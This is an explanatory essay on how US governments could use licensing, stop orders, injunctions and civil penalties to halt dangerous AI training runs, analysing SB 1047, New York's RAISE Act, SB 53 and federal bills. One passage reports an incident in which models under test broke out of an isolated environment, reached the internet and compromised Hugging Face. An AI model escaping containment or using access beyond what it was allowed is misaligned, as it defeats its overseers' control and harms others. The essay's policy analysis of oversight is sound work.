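# Injunctions, licensing and civil penalties as ways to stop dangerous AI development without criminal charges

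## Two legal routes to stopping a training run

A government that wants to stop a company from building a dangerous AI system has two legal routes. It can make the work a crime and prosecute the people who do it, or it can use civil and administrative law to require permission before the work starts, order the company to stop, ask a judge to order it to stop, or fine it for breaking the rules. The state usually has less to prove in a civil case, partly because the case doesn't end in a criminal conviction.

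In the United States, most of this exists as bills rather than law in force. The best-known civil examples are California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and New York's RAISE Act. The clearest criminal proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders (I-VT) and Representative Greg Casar (D-TX) introduced in September 2026.

### What a training run is, and why the timing matters

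A training run is the continuous computation, lasting weeks or months, that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process a huge amount of text and other data, while a program repeatedly makes small adjustments to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to a user's input. When the run ends, the weights are the model, and the chips can be used for other work.

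Lawmakers mostly distinguish big training runs from small ones by the number of arithmetic operations they use. Biometric Update, in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, described a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that covers any model needing more than 10^26 operations to train. The count is crude because it measures the work that went into a model, which is only a rough indication of what the model can do. But an inspector can estimate the count before a run starts from the number of chips and the planned length of the run, while nobody can reliably estimate a model's capabilities that early.

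While a training run is under way, authorities can act against a company they can locate and a data centre that uses a great deal of electricity. Once the run ends, the model's weights are files that an employee or a thief can copy or the company can publish, and running a copy takes a small fraction of the hardware needed to train the model. A court can order the company to delete its own copies, but it can do very little about copies held by people it can't identify.

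Developers save a model's weights at intervals during training, so a company that halts a run on day 30 still has a partly trained model and can resume from the last save. An order that only requires the company to switch off its chips would leave it with that model.

This is the main case for acting on precursor development, meaning training or research that could lead to a prohibited system but has not yet produced one. A recent incident gives it some support. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law that applied only once a product reached customers would have come too late. But OpenAI had already trained the models far enough to test them, so the incident is better evidence for acting before release than for stopping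 a training run partway through.

The case against stopping the run is that the state would be acting on a prediction. On day 30 no one has been hurt, and no one knows what the finished model will be able to do. Critics of strict controls also warn that slowing American development could weaken the country's competitiveness, according to *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Much of the disagreement is about which mistake is easier to undo. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they have spread, whereas a company can resume a run that the state wrongly stopped, although its chips will have sat idle and it will have lost ground to competitors.

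### The tools, and how much proof each needs

Criminal law can reach people before they cause the harm they intend, through inchoate offences such as attempt and conspiracy. A person commits an attempt by intending a crime and taking a substantial step towards it, such as prying at a window with a crowbar to commit a burglary. A conspiracy is an agreement between two or more people to commit a crime, and many statutes also require that one of them do something, however small, to carry it out. Renting the chips and starting the training run might be a substantial step towards building a forbidden AI system, and a decision in a board meeting might be an agreement to build one. For either offence, prosecutors have to show what particular people meant to do.

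The civil tools mostly look at what the company did or failed to do.

| Tool | Who issues it | What it does | If the company ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | An agency, before the work starts | Makes an activity lawful that is otherwise unlawful | Unlicensed work is a violation in itself; the agency can also withdraw a licence |
| Stop order | An agency, with no need to ask a court first | Commands the company to cease an activity | The agency seeks penalties or asks a court to enforce the order |
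| Injunction | A judge, normally after hearing both sides | Orders the company to do something or stop doing it | Contempt of court: fines that can mount daily, or jail for the people responsible |
| Temporary restraining order | A judge, in an emergency, sometimes after hearing only one side | Holds matters still until the court can hear both sides | Contempt of court |
| Civil penalty | A court or an agency, depending on the statute | Makes the company pay the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction | The state collects the money as a debt |

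A civil penalty is the only one of the three measures that doesn't itself stop the training run. It makes the violation expensive, but a company that expects to earn more from the model than it would owe in penalties may pay them and keep training.

Recent federal bills include several of these tools. Varona (2026), in *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, reported on a bipartisan bill of July 2026 that would let the Department of Homeland Security issue stop orders to shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm". The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would instead require developers to submit their models to a Department of Energy testing programme before putting them on the market, with steep daily fines for refusing. Developers would also have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Because the testing requirement applies to deployment,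 a company could finish its training run and have the weights before testing began.

The standard of proof is how sure the decision-maker must be before ruling against someone. American law has three main standards. Most civil cases require a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the party with the burden must show that its claim is more likely than not, which lawyers often describe as anything over 50 percent. Some civil cases with unusually grave consequences, such as ending a parent's rights over a child, require clear and convincing evidence, meaning that the claim is highly probable. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which judges are generally unwilling to express as a number.

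A single statute can provide both routes. The *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025), a bill from Sen. Hawley's office, has a criminal penalty clause and a civil one. The criminal clause covers a person who wilfully violates the prohibition, or wilfully attempts or conspires to do so. The civil clause covers a person who violates the prohibition, or a regulation, order or licence that carries it out, and omits the word "wilfully". The same shipment of technology could fall under both clauses. The government could win a civil case by proving the shipment, but in a criminal case it would also need to prove wilfulness and meet a higher standard of proof.

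### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, before releasing its full text, as Axios noted in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. Sanders introduced the Senate version, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. The sponsors present the bill partly as a way to hold developers to their promises. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders's office quoted past commitments by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if the technology outran their safeguards. The companies made these commitments voluntarily and can rewrite them.

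The bill has two prohibitions that work very differently. The first is permanent and covers artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined this as AI whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Their 23 September release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, narrowed the definition to AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". The newer wording no longer covers a system that only equals people at most things.

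Both wordings describe a finished system by what it can do. During a training run there is no finished system to test, so a prosecutor using this prohibition at that stage would have to charge an attempt or a conspiracy and prove that the people in charge were trying to build a superintelligence. They would presumably deny this and say they were building a better coding assistant.

The second prohibition, a pause, avoids most of that problem because the training is itself the violation, so a prosecutor would not need to show what the model might have become. It covers "advanced" systems, which the House bill generally defines as those trained with at least 10^25 operations, a figure the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. During the pause, The Standard reported, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one not yet released.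 *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would begin at once and end when the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

Sanders and Casar would penalize anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban. People would face up to 20 years in prison, a term Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty," which MeriTalk describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business.

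*A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, from Tom's Guide, reported that the prison terms apply to certain company decision-makers, and to individuals outside the company, who violate the law recklessly. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway, and it is easier to prove than intent. Under ordinary criminal law a person can only attempt what they mean to do, so recklessness is an awkward basis for an attempt charge. It is much better suited to enforcing the pause, because an executive who suspected that a run was over the limit and let it continue could be guilty of a completed violation.

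The bill is less purely criminal than its publicity suggests. Tom's Guide lists several powers that could work without a conviction. Companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute qualifying models, and approval again before deploying them. The department could order someone to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. A company could lose its authorisation, and could forfeit intellectual property and assets connected with a violation. Stan describes the permission as a charter, which any company building or selling advanced AI would need once the pause ended. In the terms used above, these powers amount to a licence and a stop order. Neither Sanders and Casar's summary nor Tom's Guide mentions injunctions or civil penalties.

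Neither version has become law. In *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, published by the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026. The Trump administration also ruled out mandatory licensing before new models are released in Executive Order 14409, and a charter requirement is a form of mandatory licensing.

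### An invented case

The following invented case applies to every tool. A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion starts a training run that will last 100 days and use slightly more than 10^26 operations. The computing costs $10 million a day, so the run will cost $1 billion, or 5 percent of annual turnover. The law requires certain safeguards for a run of this size. On day 30, an employee gives the authorities internal documents suggesting that those safeguards are missing.

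By then the company has spent $300 million, and 70 days and $700 million remain. If the pace is steady, the run has used roughly 3 × 10^25 operations. It passed the 10^25 mark of the Sanders–Casar bill on about day 10 and won't pass 10^26 until the very end. A law that covers only models which have already used 10^26 operations would apply to this run only when it is nearly over. A law with that threshold also has to cover runs that a company plans to take past 10^26.

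The documents only suggest a violation. They may be out of date, or the employee may not know about a safeguard that another team put in place. The company hasn't yet had a chance to respond. Even if every page is accurate, missing safeguards are evidence that the company broke a duty, not that anyone set out to build a forbidden system.

Three questions apply to any legal tool the authorities use on day 30, and one of them is who must prove what. A prosecutor must prove the whole case beyond reasonable doubt, while under a licensing law the company may have had to show that its safeguards worked before it could start training.

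How soon the run stops also matters. If the authorities act on day 30 of a 100-day run, a tool that takes ten days stops it on day 40, with 60 percent of the work undone. If the tool takes more than 70 days, the run finishes first, and the authorities have to try to control the finished weights. Criminal charges may not stop the run in time, because a prosecution is meant to produce a verdict and a sentence. Arrests or a seizure of the machines might halt the run, but the charge alone doesn't.

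Finally, due process, the constitutional right to notice and a fair hearing when the state takes liberty or property, normally requires a hearing before the state acts, though in a real emergency the state can sometimes act first and hold the hearing promptly afterwards. If the two sides argue for ten days before an order takes effect, the company can keep training during that time. But if the order comes first and the documents turn out to be wrong, the company has lost about $10 million for each day its chips stood idle.

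## What SB 1047 and the RAISE Act allowed a state to stop

The authorities can act on day 30 of the invented run only if the company has broken a law. California's legislature passed a bill in August 2024, SB 1047, that would probably have given them such a law, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. New York enacted its RAISE Act, but the legislature then rewrote it, removing a ban on releasing dangerous models and a clause that let the attorney general ask for an injunction. Even the original RAISE Act would have been little use on day 30, because most of its duties began only when a company deployed a model.

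### SB 1047 as it reached the governor

The enrolled version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the final text that both houses approved, applied to "covered models." Until 2027, these were models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, at a cost of more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. Fine-tuning, or further training of an existing model, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency could change the operation thresholds, but the dollar thresholds would change only with inflation. In June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that 10^26 operations was roughly ten times what any existing model had needed.

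The hypothetical training run meets both conditions because it uses slightly over 10^26 operations and costs $1 billion. On day 30, the company's lawyers could argue that no covered model exists yet, but they would probably lose because the bill's main duties applied before a developer began training. They could more cleverly argue that the company had always planned to stop at 9 × 10^25 operations. The state would then have to prove the real plan from budgets, chip contracts and internal schedules.

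Section 22603(a) required a developer, before training began, to protect the model against theft and tampering, including by sophisticated attackers, and to be able to shut down the training and every copy of the model it controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, put senior staff in charge of following it, publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the attorney general, who could ask for the full one. It also had a general duty to take reasonable care to implement other measures to keep the model from posing unreasonable risks.

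The protocol matters most for stopping a training run. The developer chose much of its content, but the protocol had to describe how the developer would test for catastrophic risk and under what conditions it would carry out a full shutdown. It had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check whether the developer had met them. The developer also had to implement the protocol as written, and failing to do so would have violated state law. If the protocol promised a safety test on day 20 and the company skipped it, the attorney general could have sued without proving that the model was dangerous.

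The bill didn't require a company to get a licence. Once the safeguards were in place, the company could start training without anyone's permission or approval of its protocol. The Assembly committee stressed to members that the bill created no licensing regime and didn't ban models above a certain size.

The ban in section 22603(c) of SB 1047 applied to what a developer did with a model after training it. A developer could not use a covered model, or make it available to the public, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm." The main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The definition also covered the same level of harm from a model that, with little human oversight, did something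 that would be a crime if a person did it.

The ban exempted use exclusively for training or reasonable evaluation. A company could therefore train and test a model that it suspected of being catastrophically dangerous, but could not use it to write code for its own engineers, even if nobody outside the company had access to it.

An attorney general would have had one argument that the bill restricted training itself. The protocol had to lay out procedures for meeting the developer's duty to take reasonable care to avoid *producing* an unreasonably dangerous model, and continuing a reckless run arguably broke that duty. But that case would depend on a prediction about the finished model, so it would be far harder to win than a case about a shutdown switch that the company never installed.

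### What the attorney general could have asked a court for

Section 22606 allowed the attorney general to bring a civil action and ask for several remedies under different conditions. The main civil penalty was available only if the violation had killed or injured someone, damaged or stolen property, or created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. The attorney general could ask a judge for an injunction over any violation of the chapter, without showing any of these.

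If this bill had been law in the invented case, the company could not legally have retaliated against the employee for taking the documents to the attorney general with reasonable cause to believe they showed a breach. The attorney general could have demanded the full protocol and compared it with the documents. If safeguards that the law required before training were missing, the company would have been in violation since day one, and the state could have asked a court on day 30 to order the company to install them or to halt the run until it had.

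The penalty would have been much harder to get, because a partly trained model on the company's own machines is probably not an imminent threat unless it has already shown dangerous behaviour in testing. If the state had shown such a threat, it could have collected at most 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation, which comes to $100 million for the whole hypothetical training run.

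The attorney general would have had to rely heavily on the employee. Developers would have had to report certain safety incidents within 72 hours, and outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. But the signed statement of compliance would have been due only after a company first used or released the model. Thirty days into a training run with no reported incidents, the state might have had only a redacted protocol that looked adequate.

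Under SB 1047, an order to halt a training run would have had to come from a judge, because the bill gave no agency the power to issue stop orders. It would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, but the board's main job would have been to approve regulations that the Government Operations Agency wrote.

### How the remedies changed during 2024

The enrolled bill was a compromise. The California Legislature's draft of 3 July 2024 divided the state's powers differently. It would have set up an agency, the Frontier Model Division, to issue guidance and standards, review developers' reports and advise the attorney general on possible violations. A senior officer of each developer would have had to certify compliance to the division under penalty of perjury. This was the draft's one clear connection to criminal law, since an executive could have gone to prison for lying about a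 safeguard even though skipping one carried no prison term.

The July draft also had the conditions for penalties and injunctions the other way round. The state could seek a civil penalty even if the violation had hurt nobody, but it could get an injunction only if the model had already caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The draft did list some drastic orders that a court could make in those cases, including a full shutdown and deletion of the model.

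In August the legislature dropped the Frontier Model Division and the perjury clause, and moved the harm condition from the injunction to the main penalty. On day 30 of the invented run, the July version would have allowed a fine but probably no order to stop, while the enrolled version would have allowed a request for an order to stop but probably no fine. The enrolled version was therefore the better law for a government trying to stop training before any harm occurs, even though the amendments as a whole were a concession to the industry.

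The change had a drawback, because the state may also want the company's saved weights deleted or locked away. The attorney general could still have asked for deletion under the enrolled text, which allowed injunctive relief and any other relief the court considered appropriate. But a judge asked to order the destruction of an asset worth $300 million would have looked for a clear sign that the legislature wanted this, and the enrolled text no longer contained the sentence that said so.

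The legislature also softened the standard for protocols. In July a protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce an unreasonably dangerous model. By August it had to set out procedures that would satisfy a duty of reasonable care, the ordinary standard in negligence cases. A court would compare the company's conduct with what a careful developer would have done, and the bill directed courts to consider how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models.

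### The dispute over acting before harm

Many of these changes followed a letter from Anthropic (2024), one of the companies the bill would have covered. On 23 July it told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would not support the bill as it stood. Its main complaint was pre-harm enforcement, meaning legal action against a violation that has not yet injured anyone.

Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. Its own staff, including its chief executive, had spent months drafting a safety policy and then found many ambiguities the first time they applied it to a product. It said a state agency with no experience of building these models could easily write the wrong requirements, and the industry would have to follow them. The company also objected to detailed duties before training, because a run can last several months and a developer can't describe on the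 first day every test it will carry out at the end.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Developers would have to write and publish a safety protocol but could decide what went into it. If a weakness in the protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability even if someone else had misused the model. The threat of liability would push companies, which know more about their own systems than the state does, to find out what works. Anthropic added that people who honestly doubted the risks could choose not to guard against them, at their own risk.

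The problem with liability is that most of the risk falls on people other than the developer. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue can't meaningfully compensate the victims of a mass-casualty attack, and once its losses exceed its assets, a larger disaster costs it nothing more. Liability is also weakest against a developer that sincerely believes its model is safe, which may be the most dangerous kind of developer.

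Supporters of the bill made a similar reply. The Assembly committee quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would almost certainly mean regulating too late. It also argued that the duties were modest because they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, told the committee that the past decade had shown what happens when technology grows without anyone evaluating the risks. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

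Both sides would have let the state act before any harm in some cases. Under Anthropic's proposal, it could still act if a company failed to write, publish or implement its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. In the invented case, the state could therefore have acted on day 30 even under Anthropic's proposal if the company had promised the missing safeguards in its own protocol, but not if only a state rule required them. The two sides mainly disagreed about who should decide what counts as safe enough, and in 2024 Anthropic had a decent argument that the state was not ready to decide.

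The legislature made some concessions. For example, the July draft required developers to have, before training, a protocol detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. The enrolled bill instead let them record those details during testing and keep the records.

On 21 August Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the new bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though it was not certain. One remaining concern was that the attorney general could enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm occurred. Anthropic called this power much narrower than the earlier pre-harm enforcement but still open to overreach. It was right that pre-harm penalties had been narrowed, but the legislature had widened the power to seek injunctions.

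### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 for reasons that had little to do with injunctions. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and the computation used to develop them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, while applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system.

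The first objection is a good one. The Government Operations Agency could have lowered the threshold for operations starting in 2027, but the $100 million condition would have stayed, so the bill could not have covered a cheap model that was good at designing pathogens. The second objection is much weaker as applied to training. Nobody has deployed the model during a training run, so there is no setting to examine, and a law that applies only once a company uses its model cannot stop the training.

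Newsom accepted the principle behind SB 1047. He wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that bad actors should face clear and enforceable consequences. He wanted the state to base its rules on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

### The RAISE Act, before and after its amendment

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 resembled SB 1047 in several ways, but it did not require safeguards during training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) required a safety protocol and appropriate safeguards "before deploying" a frontier model, and its definition of deployment excluded training, development and evaluation. The company in the invented case could have trained for 100 days without safeguards, as long as it had them in place before deploying the model.

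The bill restricted first-time developers even less. It applied only to "large developers," defined as companies that had already trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million on training such models. A company 30 days into its first big training run did not yet meet that definition.

The RAISE bill was strong at the point of deployment. It prohibited deployment that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and the attorney general could seek both an injunction and a penalty without showing that anyone had been harmed. It was stricter in that one respect than the enrolled SB 1047, which reserved its main penalty for cases of harm or imminent risk.

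Governors of New York often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon amend it, through what lawyers there call a chapter amendment. Governor Kathy Hochul signed RAISE on that understanding. The amending bill, S. 8828, became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York 2025-2026 Regular Session* (2026) by LegiPlex, a legislative tracking service. The bill's text, which the New York State Senate (2026) published in January, repeals the entire original article and replaces it with one that has neither the deployment ban nor the injunction. Summaries of RAISE conflict because some describe the first version and some the second.

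| | As passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main companies covered | Those that have trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million training such models | Those with revenue over $500 million that have trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations |
| Harm in view | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
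| Deploying a model at unreasonable risk | Unlawful | No equivalent rule |
| Injunction | Yes | No |
| Largest penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Filing needed to develop a model | None | A current disclosure statement |

The new version of the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it handles catastrophic risk. It must regularly send a new office in the Department of Financial Services summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek a penalty if the company fails to publish or report, makes a materially false statement about these risks or its framework, or violates the framework.

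The amendment improved one thing by covering developers that have started a training run and intend to take it past 10^26 operations. The company in the invented case therefore could not claim on day 30 that the law didn't apply yet. If its own framework had promised the missing safeguards, the attorney general could sue immediately. But the run would continue, and the maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, about what the company spends on computing every two and a half hours.

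Section 1428 forbids a large developer to "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. This makes unregistered development unlawful, as a licensing law would. But the statement only has to identify the company, its addresses, its main owners and the people to contact. The section sets no safety test for the office to apply, so a developer with terrible safeguards can go ahead if it files an accurate statement and pays its share. A developer that ignores the requirement faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing.

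New York's attorney general may still be able to seek an injunction under section 63(12) of the state's Executive Law, a much older law that allows the attorney general to ask a court to halt repeated or persistent illegality in a business. The RAISE Act leaves existing remedies in place, so a company that kept violating its own framework might be vulnerable to such a suit. But the legislature deleted an injunction clause from RAISE, and a judge who knew this might hesitate to grant an injunction under another statute, particularly to halt a $1 billion project over a breach that carries a $1 million penalty.

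### SB 53, California's second attempt

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Wiener wrote this bill too, but it leaves out SB 1047's pre-training safeguards, its ban on dangerous use and the attorney general's power to seek an injunction. Large developers must publish, implement and comply with a frontier AI framework, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

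The amended RAISE Act closely follows SB 53's model. The version before Hochul's amendments differed much more from SB 53, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53, praising its use of disclosure in place of the "prescriptive technical mandates" it had disliked in SB 1047. SB 53 is fairly close to what the company had asked for in July 2024, but without the new liability for catastrophes. The state can enforce the commitments a developer publishes, but the developer decides how much to promise. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

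Critics wanted the state to keep some authority over the safeguards themselves. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the original RAISE Act to SB 53 because RAISE required reasonable protections and prohibited companies from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The group argued that this gave the public recourse against a company that failed to protect it. New York removed this rule four months later.

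On day 30, SB 53 would leave California in much the same position as New York. The employee's documents might prove that the company had broken its framework, and a penalty might follow. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the attorney general to seek injunctions against unlawful business practices, but using it to stop a training run would be novel, and the company would have strong reason to fight the case for 70 days.

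### Whether federal law would displace state powers

Congress could take some of these powers away through preemption, the rule that federal law overrides conflicting state law. It can expressly forbid states to regulate a subject. Even if it doesn't, a court may set a state law aside if a company can't obey both it and federal law, if it obstructs what Congress was trying to do, or if federal rules cover the field so fully that they leave no room for state rules. An executive order can't preempt state law without a federal statute or the Constitution behind it, so the Trump administration's opposition to mandatory licensing does not itself prevent a state from requiring a licence.

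State legislators have planned for federal action. SB 1047 included a section making it inapplicable where federal law preempted it. The amended RAISE Act lets New York's new office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own, if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. In 2024, Newsom and Anthropic thought California might have to act because Congress had not, and Anthropic doubted that Congress would act in time.

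The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced, is the most detailed federal proposal of 2026 and shares much of its wording with the state laws. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as SB 1047 and RAISE, and it defines catastrophic risk in nearly the same words as New York's amended law, with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion. Like the state laws, it would require large developers to publish a framework and comply with it.

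It would go further than either state on what the framework must contain. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements by regulation, and developers would have to pay for an independent compliance audit every year. Federally licensed outside organisations would also assess developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. The licence allows an organisation to assess developers and is not a permit to train models.

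The assessors would ask whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. That question is much broader than whether a company kept its promises, and an answer on day 30 of a training run would be close to guesswork. But nobody would have to answer it to establish that a safeguard is missing, and a federal regulator could set clear minimum safeguards, which neither California nor New York currently does.

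The bill would also let state attorneys general opt in to receiving certain reports and referrals. This could help states find out about violations, which SB 1047 left to whistleblowers to reveal. But a state would still need its own law to enforce, or a power under the federal one, before it could take a company to court.

As of October 2026, California and New York would lose less from federal preemption than people arguing over it suggest. The AI-specific rules they would lose are mostly duties to publish and report, with fairly small penalties, because neither state has enacted a specific power to halt a training run. The larger loss would come later, because a broad enough federal clause would stop any state from passing a bill like SB 1047 and might also stop attorneys general from trying to use their general business laws against a dangerous training run.

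## Requiring a licence before training starts

Under a disclosure law like New York's, the authorities in the invented case have to find a promise the company broke, then find a court willing to act on it. A licensing law would shift most of that burden to the company, which would need permission before it started training. Training without permission would be unlawful even if the company's safeguards were excellent and nobody there meant to build anything dangerous.

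No federal or state law in the United States requires a licence to train an AI model. Politicians have proposed many kinds of approval and testing since 2023, but most would apply when a company releases a model, after training has finished.

### How a licensing scheme works

The law needs a threshold so that companies know which training runs require a licence. Most drafters choose a number of computing operations. Because a company needs the licence before training starts, the threshold has to apply to the number of operations it plans to use. The law should also make a company apply before extending a smaller run past the threshold, or companies will start below it and continue past it without a licence.

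The company then applies for the licence, describing the hardware, the planned length of the run, the people responsible, and how it will protect the weights and halt the training. The agency can check much of this itself. For example, an inspector can watch the company shut down a trial run, or send in specialists to test its security by trying to steal a file. The agency can't ask for tests of the finished model because it doesn't exist yet. The best substitutes are results from the company's previous models and from small versions of the new one.

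A good statute sets a deadline for the decision and specifies what happens if the agency misses it. If applications are then approved automatically, an overworked agency will let through training runs that nobody has examined, but if they are refused automatically, it can block the whole industry without giving a reason. Companies can sue a federal agency over unreasonable delay, but the suit may well take longer than the review.

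An agency can also approve a run on conditions, such as stopping at 3 × 10^25 operations to test the partly trained model and report the results. The invented run reaches that point on about day 30, so this condition would have involved the agency at the same time as the employee did, and given it better evidence.

A licence for a single training run ends with the run, while a company's licence lasts for years and needs renewing. Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act, a company that applies for renewal on time can generally keep working under the old licence until the agency decides. Before suspending or revoking a licence, the agency generally has to give the holder written notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the violation was wilful or public health, interest or safety requires faster action.

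The main legal effect of requiring a licence is to put the burden of proof on the company. In a federal licensing hearing, the applicant normally has to show that it meets the standard, because the Administrative Procedure Act places the burden on whoever is asking for the order. If nobody can tell whether the company's safeguards work, it doesn't get a licence, whereas the same uncertainty would help it in a lawsuit to stop the training run. The state loses this advantage once it grants the licence, because an agency that wants to revoke a licence is the one asking for an order and generally has to prove its case.

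Intent matters much less in a licensing case than in a criminal one. To show that a company trained without a licence, the state needs to prove that the run took place, that it was large enough to need a licence and that the company had none. An executive who honestly misread the rules might get a smaller penalty, but the run would still be unlawful if the legislature wrote the rule without requiring intent.

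### Nuclear reactors

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 makes it unlawful to manufacture, possess or use a nuclear reactor without a licence, now issued by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The applicant must supply enough technical information for the commission to find that the reactor will provide "adequate protection" for public health and safety. Before a plant starts up, the commission must also have reasonable assurance that the plant can run without endangering the public.

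An applicant cannot start until the regulator grants a licence, which can take years. Southern Nuclear applied in March 2008 to build and operate two reactors at Plant Vogtle in Georgia and got its licence in February 2012. An executive order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, but even that is more than five times the length of the hypothetical training run.

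The traditional procedure for licensing reactors has two stages, which would suit AI well. A company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it. The commission can grant the construction permit before the design is complete, as long as it is reasonably confident that the company can settle the open safety questions before the plant runs. An AI agency could similarly approve a training run based on the company's plans and safeguards, then decide whether to allow release after the model has been tested.

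Labour unions objected to this arrangement in the 1950s, when a company wanted to build an experimental reactor near Detroit. They feared that regulators would find it hard to refuse an operating licence after the company had spent heavily on construction. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), the Supreme Court sided with the regulators and noted that the company was building at its own risk. The plant got its operating licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted without harming the public. The accident doesn't show that sunk costs swayed anyone, but an agency deciding whether a company may release a model that cost $1 billion to train would face the pressure the unions described.

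The comparison with nuclear reactors fails in two ways. A half-built reactor has no fuel and can't melt down, whereas a half-trained model already works to some extent, and someone can steal it or lose control of it in testing. Permission to start therefore matters more for AI than for reactors. Nuclear engineers can also calculate what happens when a pump fails, but nobody can calculate from a training plan what the finished model will do. An AI agency that demanded the same level of assurance might never approve anything.

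### Drug trials

Before a company tests a new drug in people, it sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The company may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold, an order to delay or suspend the trial.

The FDA can impose a hold on a drug's first trial if volunteers would face an "unreasonable and significant risk" of illness or injury, or if the researchers aren't qualified. It can also impose one if the application lacks enough information to assess the risk, so it doesn't need to show that the drug is dangerous. An official can impose the hold by telephone and send the written reasons up to 30 days later. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to respond. It can also halt a trial already under way.

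The FDA's system for approving drug trials fits AI training better than nuclear licensing does. The FDA lets a trial start before anyone knows what the drug will do in people, because the trial is how they find out. It judges the plan instead, and companies start with a few dozen volunteers before moving on to hundreds or thousands. Selling the drug requires a separate approval, with far more evidence. An AI company could likewise train up to an agreed number of operations, test the saved weights and then continue.

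However, trial volunteers have consented to the risk, and they stop taking the drug when the trial ends. A dangerous model could hurt people who had not consented, and a stolen copy would keep working after the agency had halted the training run. The FDA can also review an application in 30 days because it has experienced reviewers and established tests. A new AI agency would have neither, so it would often fail to object only because nobody had read the application.

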